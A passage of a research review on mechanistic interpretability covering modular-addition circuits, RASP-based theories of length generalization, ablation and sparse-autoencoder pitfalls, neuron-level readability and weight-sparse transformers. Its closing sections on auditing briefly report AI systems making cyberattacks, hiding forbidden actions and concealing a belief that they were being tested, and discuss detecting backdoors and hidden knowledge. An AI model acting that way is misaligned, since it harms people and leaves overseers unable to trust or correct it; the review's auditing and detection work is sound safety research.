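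This is good evidence that the first-layer representations are alike. But Zhong and colleagues' measures did distinguish their two kinds of network. The two inputs' effects on the logits had a similarity of 99 percent in their Pizza example and 33 percent in their Clock example. The networks may share a representation but differ in how attention contributes to the result.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* describes both as versions of a more general algorithm. Each neuron responds to a set of answers that are close together on its circle, and the network finds the one answer that belongs to the right set on every circle. If the circles are chosen at random, the number *m* required for a modulus *n* satisfies

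$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

Here ρ is the desired probability of success, and δ sets how far the correct logit must be above the others. With ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, four circles are enough for a modulus of 59, and seven are enough for 3,481 (59²). The number of circles in trained networks grew logarithmically with the modulus, as the theorem predicts. But the theorem assumes wave-like neurons, which researchers had first discovered by examining trained networks. It also doesn't apply to every architecture. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings use about *n*/2 circles.

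Rosario Freytes (2026) argues in *Architecture Before the Formula* that no single standard for calling two computations the same is right for every scientific question. The disagreement over Clock and Pizza limits how detailed predictions of mechanisms can be. Someone who knew the task and the architecture might have predicted several circles, but would have needed the experiments to know how a given network combines them.

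### Short programs

The fourth premise needs an account of which solution training tends to produce when several fit the data. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley et al., 2023) proposed that transformers tend to learn the solution with the shortest program in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP. RASP-L programs have no loops and store only small whole numbers. They can compare two positions or move to a neighboring one, but can't do other arithmetic with positions.

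This idea leads to a conjecture about length generalization, the ability to handle inputs longer than those in training. A transformer that has learned its training data nearly perfectly is likely to generalize to longer inputs if a single transformer can represent the solution for every length, the solution is a simple RASP-L program, and the training data rules out any shorter program that fails on longer inputs.

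Zhou and colleagues could write short programs for four of the seven tasks they tested: counting from one number to another, finding the most common symbol, sorting, and copying a list without repeated symbols. On these tasks, networks succeeded on inputs at least ten tokens longer than any in training. The researchers found no short program for addition, parity or copying a list with repeats, and networks failed on longer inputs in all three. The two copying tasks need different programs because an induction head can always find the next symbol when none repeats, but when the list contains only two different symbols, the network has to keep track of exact positions.

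These results are weaker than they look, because Zhou and colleagues designed RASP-L to exclude operations that they expected transformers to have trouble learning. They also counted a task as hard when they couldn't write a short program for it, though one may exist.

In their other experiments, they used the conjecture to choose changes to the tasks, which makes these better tests. Writing a sum with its last digit first shortens the program, since each carry then depends on the digit just written. With this order and labels to mark matching digits, most networks trained on numbers of more than 40 digits could add 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when carries ran through the whole sum. With the digits in the usual order, they failed on such carries. Writing out the running parity helped in the same way. Earlier work had already found that reversed addition is easier, so the most telling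 result may be that written steps made the networks less accurate at finding the most common symbol. For that task, the steps that seem natural to people require a longer program than the original task does.

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) later made the conjecture more exact. It uses C-RASP, a version of the language based on counting, and proves a length-generalization guarantee for any function with a C-RASP program that uses position only in a periodic or local way. The proof uses an idealized model called a Limit Transformer.

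A guarantee that holds for long enough training inputs may have little practical use. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that, in one part of C-RASP, the input length needed to tell two programs apart can grow exponentially with their size. For example, if a program accepts only the text made of exactly 1,000 copies of the letter *a*, no shorter text can distinguish it from a program that rejects everything. Writing 1,000 in binary takes 10 digits and writing a million takes 20, so doubling the number of digits in the program raises the required length from a thousand to a million.

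*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) describes C-RASP as the most predictive account of length generalization so far, but cites a proof that no general method can calculate the required length for all of C-RASP. It derives computable limits for restricted parts of the language, where the number of training examples needed can grow exponentially with the size of the smallest program.

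All of this concerns what networks get right, and Zhou and colleagues stress that they don't claim a trained network contains the program. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, looked for programs inside small trained networks. They first rewrote each network in a related language, as an enormous program with a separate variable for every path through the layers. They then removed every part that had little effect on the output and replaced learned operations with simple ones, such as "attend to positions with the same token". They counted the result as faithful if it matched the network's output at every relevant position on at least 90 percent of inputs.

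For networks that handled longer inputs, the method often produced a short, readable program. One program found the majority symbol by counting each symbol, another copied text with an induction head, and a third checked nested brackets by counting them. The method didn't succeed on networks that failed on longer inputs, which Huang and colleagues take to mean that those networks use more entangled mechanisms. Part of the difference could come from the method itself, because it replaces layer normalization with a linear step, and this approximation tends to work for the networks that generalize.

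These are the most direct results in favor of the fourth premise, but they show only that training found a short program, not that it found the shortest one. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) also objects that a short program isn't necessarily easy to learn. Training might find it by chance in a small network, but a large network probably starts with many computations mixed together, and training has to find one worth strengthening. RASP-L is a language for exact, rule-based tasks, so it gives no obvious way to measure the simplicity of a belief update or a regression.

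### Probability under random initialization

Another way to measure simplicity is to ask how often the architecture would produce a solution by chance. Feder and Urbanke apply a framework that Feder and colleagues proposed in 2025, in which random starting weights define a probability distribution ρ over predictors. The architecture-based complexity of a predictor *Q* is then

$$-\log_2 \rho(\text{predictors within } \varepsilon \text{ of } Q)$$

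A predictor *Q* has a complexity of 1,000 bits if one in every 2¹⁰⁰⁰ random settings of the weights gives nearly the same predictions as *Q*. Unlike program length, this measure requires no choice of programming language and applies to any predictor.

The complexity also limits how much data learning requires. *A Layered Simplex Architecture for Large Alphabets* (2026) gives a bound for an ideal learner that averages over all settings of the weights according to how well they fit the data. The learner's average extra loss per token is at most ε plus the complexity divided by the number of tokens. With a complexity of 1,000 bits and a million tokens, the second term is 0.001 bits.

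Feder and Urbanke derive a test from this. If an architecture can represent the best predictor, the remaining loss should fall roughly in inverse proportion to the amount of training. If it can't, the loss should level off. In the task with changing labels, doubling the training of eight-layer networks cut the gap to informed Bayes by a little more than half, from 0.0057 to 0.0024 bits. Quadrupling the training of two-layer networks cut it only from 0.105 to 0.091 bits. These results fit the theory, but each comparison involves only two amounts of training, and small networks would also stop improving under many other accounts.

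Nobody can yet use this measure to predict what a transformer will learn, because the probabilities are too hard to calculate. Feder and Urbanke can calculate complexities for a much simpler architecture but not for transformers. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates a related quantity, the probability that random weights land in the region around the trained weights of a 31-million-parameter language model. This estimate covers only one of the regions where a network might make the same predictions, and it requires a trained network.

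Gradient descent may also favor solutions other than those that random weights produce most often. *Neural Redshift* (2024) found that architectures have a preferred level of complexity, visible in networks with random weights, and that this preference carries over to trained networks. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) compared networks trained by gradient-based methods with randomly sampled networks that fit the training data equally well. The trained networks generalized better, but their advantage tended to shrink with more data. Random sampling may be a reasonable guide to trained networks when data are plentiful, although these experiments used networks with binary weights and measured accuracy, not mechanisms.

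The definition is also a problem for predicting mechanisms, because it adds up the probability of every setting of the weights that gives the same predictions. An induction head and a task vector that make the same predictions count toward the same total. To predict which one training will produce, the theory would need a separate probability for each mechanism, and that requires a list of the possible mechanisms.

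### A fair test on a new task

A fair test would use a task that played no part in developing the theory, and researchers would publish their prediction before training any networks. The task should also be one where predicting the same mechanism as before would be wrong.

For example, consider a hidden Markov model with three states, where each token matches the current state half of the time and is otherwise one of the other two. It moves between states with these probabilities:

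| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Each step multiplies evidence about whether the process is in C by 0.7. It multiplies evidence that favors A over B by −0.4, because the process often switches between the two. In Mess3, all evidence shrinks by the same factor.

The constrained belief update then requires a token *k* steps back to contribute 0.7ᵏ times its evidence about C and (−0.4)ᵏ times its evidence about A and B. One head can't do both, because it has only one weight for each token. Two heads can, for instance if one has weights proportional to 0.7ᵏ + (−0.4)ᵏ and the other to 0.7ᵏ − (−0.4)ᵏ. Other mixtures of the two patterns also work, but in all of them the heads' value vectors point in opposite directions along the axis that separates A from B. They may point the same way along the axis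 that separates C from the other two. The predicted heads therefore need not oppose each other completely, whereas the two heads in Mess3 do.

This calculation assumes that attention weights depend only on distance and that a linear map can recover the belief from the output of attention. The researchers should state these assumptions in advance, along with how large a deviation would count as failure. They should also name at least one rival mechanism. For example, the feed-forward layer might do the subtraction using the position vectors, and then the heads wouldn't need to oppose each other.

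To test whether nonnegative weights cause the opposed heads, one could train control networks whose attention weights can be negative and don't have to sum to one. In these networks, one head could handle the evidence about C and the other the evidence about A and B, so opposed heads would be unnecessary. If opposed heads were still just as common, the explanation would be wrong even though the prediction was right.

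The test also needs many training runs, and the researchers should report how many matched the predicted mechanism, because one regression network with three heads divided its work differently from others trained the same way. They should also change one head's output along the A–B axis and check whether the model's predictions shift by the calculated amount, since measuring attention and value vectors wouldn't be enough.

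Researchers could first check their methods on networks whose mechanism they already know. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses transformers compiled from RASP programs for this purpose and converts them into networks whose weights resemble those of trained ones. A method that can't recover the program from such a network wouldn't provide good evidence about a new task.

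If the prediction failed, the result would also help locate the error. If the networks predicted much worse than the calculated solution, training would have failed to find a solution that the architecture allows. If they predicted equally well with a different arrangement of heads, the architecture would allow more than one good solution.

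## Interpreting and auditing larger models

Researchers who study a large language model rarely have a calculated mechanism to compare it with. They mostly remove parts of the network, plot attention weights and look at what activates individual neurons. Architectural constraints affect how reliable each method is.

### Ablation and attention maps

Ablating one of two opposed heads measures how much the trained network depends on that head, which can overstate how much the task requires it. Removing the head also leaves behind whatever it was canceling. In He and colleagues' two-head regression network, the expected squared error was about 0.22. Without the negative head, the same approximate formula gives about 0.76, because the remaining head supplies only half of the gradient step and nothing cancels its baseline. A network trained with a single head from the start reaches 0.38. The ablation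 would therefore credit the second head with reducing error by about 0.54, more than three times the reduction of about 0.16 from training with two heads instead of one.

Mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over many inputs, wouldn't help here because that average is close to zero. A researcher who first compared the heads' OV circuits would see that they write in opposite directions and would know to test them together.

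Ablation can also make a part look less important than it is. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* points out that many connections are individually dispensable because the computation can take a backup route.

Attention maps, which plot a head's attention weights, can mislead because the brightest square may mark a sink in an inactive head. Multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector corrects for this. It also identifies sinks that do contribute, such as the start token in the histogram task, whose attention weight encodes the count.

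### Sparse autoencoders

The most direct way to read a feed-forward layer is to describe each neuron by the inputs that activate it. This becomes difficult if one neuron responds to several unrelated features, or if a feature is spread over many neurons. Sparse autoencoders try to undo the overlap by learning a larger set of directions, of which only a few are active at once. For an activation *h*, a basic version computes

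$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d$$

and training minimizes

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction of *h*. The second penalizes activity, so most entries of *f* (called latents) are zero for any given token. Each latent has its own direction, a column of $W_d$, and researchers label the latent by reading the texts that activate it most. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder for layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B. It has 16,384 latents, about 4.6 times the width of the residual stream, and on average about 68 are active at a token.

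An autoencoder's reconstruction leaves out part of what the model uses. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a model's residual stream usually made it predict only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. Studying circuits requires autoencoders at several layers, which can make predictions even worse. In the same discussion, Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, agreed with the general point but noted that converting a loss into computing power is difficult. Later autoencoders may do better.

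An autoencoder can also split a single structure across several latents. Levinson trained autoencoders on a small transformer whose data combined several Mess3 processes. One latent was active near one corner of the belief triangles, and another near the other two. A label for either latent would describe a region of the triangle but not show that the network tracks a probability distribution.

### The return to single neurons

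Several researchers argued in late 2026 that the field had given up on neurons too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "neuron poles" and estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90 percent of these poles have one main job, while 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. These figures depend on how strong an activation has to be to count and on what counts as one job.

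Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea more systematically on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. When they set the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations to zero, the loss rose by only 2.9 percent. Most of the neurons they studied had one role that mattered far more than any other. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether a passage would activate it. However, the passages used for comparison were random text, which is easier to rule out than closely related passages.

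The results look less encouraging as models get larger. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the increase in loss to 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if individual neurons in a large model are readable, a full account of a single prediction may therefore be longer.

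Some neurons also seem harder to interpret than they are because researchers describe only what activates them. A neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, so its output can have a stable meaning even when its inputs vary. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the password cracker John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of these represented concepts related to the fact.

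The residual stream may still have superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that transformers compress features in the stream but not in the neurons, because compression is more necessary there and interference everywhere would cause too much noise. This would fit the architecture, since feed-forward layers typically have more neurons than the stream has dimensions. This hypothesis would explain why neurons can be fairly readable while directions in the stream overlap.

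### Three circuits in six models

If architecture shapes mechanisms, models with different kinds of attention should have different circuits. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compares three Pythia models, which use ordinary attention heads, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. In grouped-query attention, each head has its own queries but shares keys and values with several others, which saves memory.

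In one task, indirect object identification, the model reads a sentence about Mary and John in which John gives something away, and it should name Mary as the recipient. The other tasks were induction and recalling facts, such as capital cities. Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until performance fell by 80 percent.

| Model | Naming the recipient | Induction | Factual recall |
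|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | More than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

(The smallest Pythia model had no working induction circuit. The last column uses facts that every model in the same family knew.)

The difference between the families is large, and size doesn't explain it, but the comparison doesn't isolate architecture. Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and that only matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention could establish the cause. The factual prompts had different formats too.

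The counts may not measure the same thing either. Each layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads but only two sets of keys and values, so removing one set disables half of the layer's attention, which is how Venkatesh explains the bottleneck. In Pythia-1.4B, removing one head disables a sixteenth of a layer's attention.

In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for both the recipient task and factual recall was in the first layer. Damaging it affects the input to every later layer, so this head may do something most tasks need rather than belong to a circuit for either one. Venkatesh's control for the recipient task removed a random head from a middle layer, which doesn't rule this out. Venkatesh also reports an abrupt change in factual recall between the two smaller Qwen models, but for the smallest gives a count of one head in the results table and eight in the text.

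*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* compares models by their internal representations rather than by counting attention heads. It makes variants of one model by altering parts outside a known circuit, then checks whether the variants' representations are more similar to the original's than to another model's. If they aren't, the two models probably share an algorithm at the chosen level of detail. On the recipient task, the agreement score averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two.

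Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B used matching algorithms for this task, so studying the smaller model could reveal how the larger one does it. GPT-2 and Pythia used different algorithms even though both have ordinary multi-head attention, so that feature alone doesn't determine the algorithm. However, the method needs a circuit that researchers have already identified, which limits its use on unfamiliar behavior.

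### One task, several circuits

Researchers studying circuits usually collect examples of a task, find one set of connections that is enough to perform it, and treat that set as the mechanism. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. Rai et al. mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their faithfulness score is 1 if a circuit alone performs as well as the whole model and 0 if it does no better than the model with the circuit's parts disabled.

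| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit's faithfulness score is as good as those of the separate circuits, although it combines two mechanisms that share only some connections. A high score therefore doesn't show that the examples share a mechanism.

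Rai and colleagues then varied the wording, complexity or subject matter within single tasks and tested whether a circuit for one variant worked on another. Across three models, they compared 136 pairs of variants. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. On the box task in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, a circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

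*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* seems to contradict this. Its researchers extracted 75 circuits for copying sequences from five Pythia models, using tokens that were common or rare in the training data. The circuits contained different connections, but those found only for one frequency range also helped with tokens from the others. In every model except the smallest, a shared core recovered at least 99 percent of performance. Repeated searches on the same kind of tokens also returned different circuits, so some of the variation comes from the search method.

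The conflict is smaller than it looks. Changing how common the tokens are doesn't change the task's structure, while asking about the eighth object instead of the first may require a different computation. On sequence completion, the closest of Rai and colleagues' tasks to copying, all nine pairs transferred in both directions. The 86 one-way results are also ambiguous, because one circuit may contain all the necessary parts of the other, plus extra ones. The seven complete failures are the clearest evidence of separate mechanisms.

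Both studies support testing circuits on new inputs instead of comparing their connections. Rai and colleagues found almost the same overlap between circuits in pairs that transferred both ways (0.54, where 1 means identical) as in pairs that transferred one way (0.55). Test results also depend on which connections researchers keep. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, keeping every outgoing connection from a selected part, instead of only the selected connections, inflated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

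### Belief states in ordinary text

Balcells and colleagues found that large models can track beliefs about hidden Markov models that researchers put in a prompt. Levinson searched Gemma-2-9B for similar representations of ordinary text, for which nobody knows what the hidden states would be.

Levinson grouped latents whose directions lay in the same small subspace, then looked for groups whose combined activity formed a triangle or its equivalent with more corners. Thirteen groups qualified. To check whether each shape added information, Levinson tested whether a token's position in it predicted the next token better than any single latent did. Five groups passed, either near the corners or in the interior, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

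Next, Levinson pushed the residual stream toward a chosen corner and had another language model judge whether the resulting text matched that corner's description. Only one group passed both tests. Its six latents seemed to separate third-person, first-person and second-person text. Levinson did not run this test on the other four groups that had passed the predictive test, because at least one corner in each lacked a reliable description.

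The successful group scored 0.419, a narrow margin over the three random groups, which scored between 0.150 and 0.358. Away from the corners, it also lost its predictive advantage, and the best single latent did better. This is a serious weakness, because a belief state should be most useful in the interior, where the model is uncertain. The group may only distinguish grammatical persons. Levinson calls the findings preliminary and says that confirming them would require text with known hidden states.

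### Networks designed to be readable

Researchers can also change the architecture so that training produces simpler circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss.

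One circuit, with nine connections, determines whether a string closes with a single or double quotation mark. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for one type of mark and negative for the other. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. Because attention weights sum to one, a head can't count the opening brackets directly, so it averages a bracket signal over all tokens so far. A later head detects a nested list when this average is high enough to exceed the score of an attention sink.

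This method should fail on long lists. Suppose each opening bracket contributes 1 and every other token 0. Two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the model failed to close longer nested lists correctly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is some of the best evidence that researchers can learn something about ordinary models from a mechanism found in a simplified one.

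Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, for both training and use, and they don't expect such models to match frontier models. They examined circuits by hand, choosing them partly because they seemed simple, and each took about a day of work. In more complicated circuits, many concepts were still spread over several parts.

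A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that researchers could interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

Less drastic changes can also help. Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 made one attribution method exact and barely affected predictions on ordinary text. Cammarata reports that almost none of the last-layer neurons in InceptionV1, an older image model, were readable, but that standard architectural improvements made 99 to 100 percent of them readable with the same model size and training data. InceptionV1 isn't a transformer, but the result suggests that some unreadable neurons are a side effect of a model's architecture.

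### Predicted mechanisms in an audit

An auditor who could predict a model's mechanisms would know what to look for, such as opposed attention heads in a model that tracks an alternating influence. In a model that compares a count with a limit, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does when it breaks lines, the auditor would look for heads that respond near the limit. Gao and colleagues suggest that circuits from sparse models could supply a list of mechanisms to look for in frontier models. This assumes that large models reuse the same patterns, which researchers have barely tested.

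A prediction also gives auditors a baseline. If the theory predicts that a head's attention will shrink by a factor of 0.55 per token and it doesn't, they have a reason to investigate. The deviation isn't necessarily a sign of danger, since the theory also fails for harmless processes such as RRXOR. To interpret the deviation, auditors would need to know how often ordinary models deviate.

An earlier version of the same model can serve as a baseline without any theory. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the originals. Some of the models had backdoors, hidden behaviors that appear only after a particular trigger. The comparison helped an auditor find behaviors that the fine-tuning had added, but it can't reveal a problem that the original model already had.

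Confirming a predicted mechanism doesn't rule out other mechanisms in the network. Gao and colleagues' quotation-mark circuit uses nine of the 41 connections between its main parts and the rest of the model. The other 32 may matter for other inputs, and this is one of the simplest circuits in a network designed to be readable. A test on ordinary inputs could confirm the circuit and still miss a backdoor that shares its parts.

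Hidden knowledge presents the same difficulty. Shone and Dunlap examined models trained to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity information. Most of the methods seemed to hide the information instead of removing it. An auditor who found the expected mechanism for withholding an answer would still need to check whether the model could produce the answer another way.

### The move away from complete explanations

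Leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now prioritizes work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

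Lindsey's reasons are mainly practical. Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so their output reveals less of it. Claude and other AI systems have also misbehaved in ways that require investigation, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. An investigator usually wants to know what influenced a particular decision, which may not require a complete account of the mechanism.

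*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Training rewards descriptions for accurate reconstruction but not directly for truth, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.
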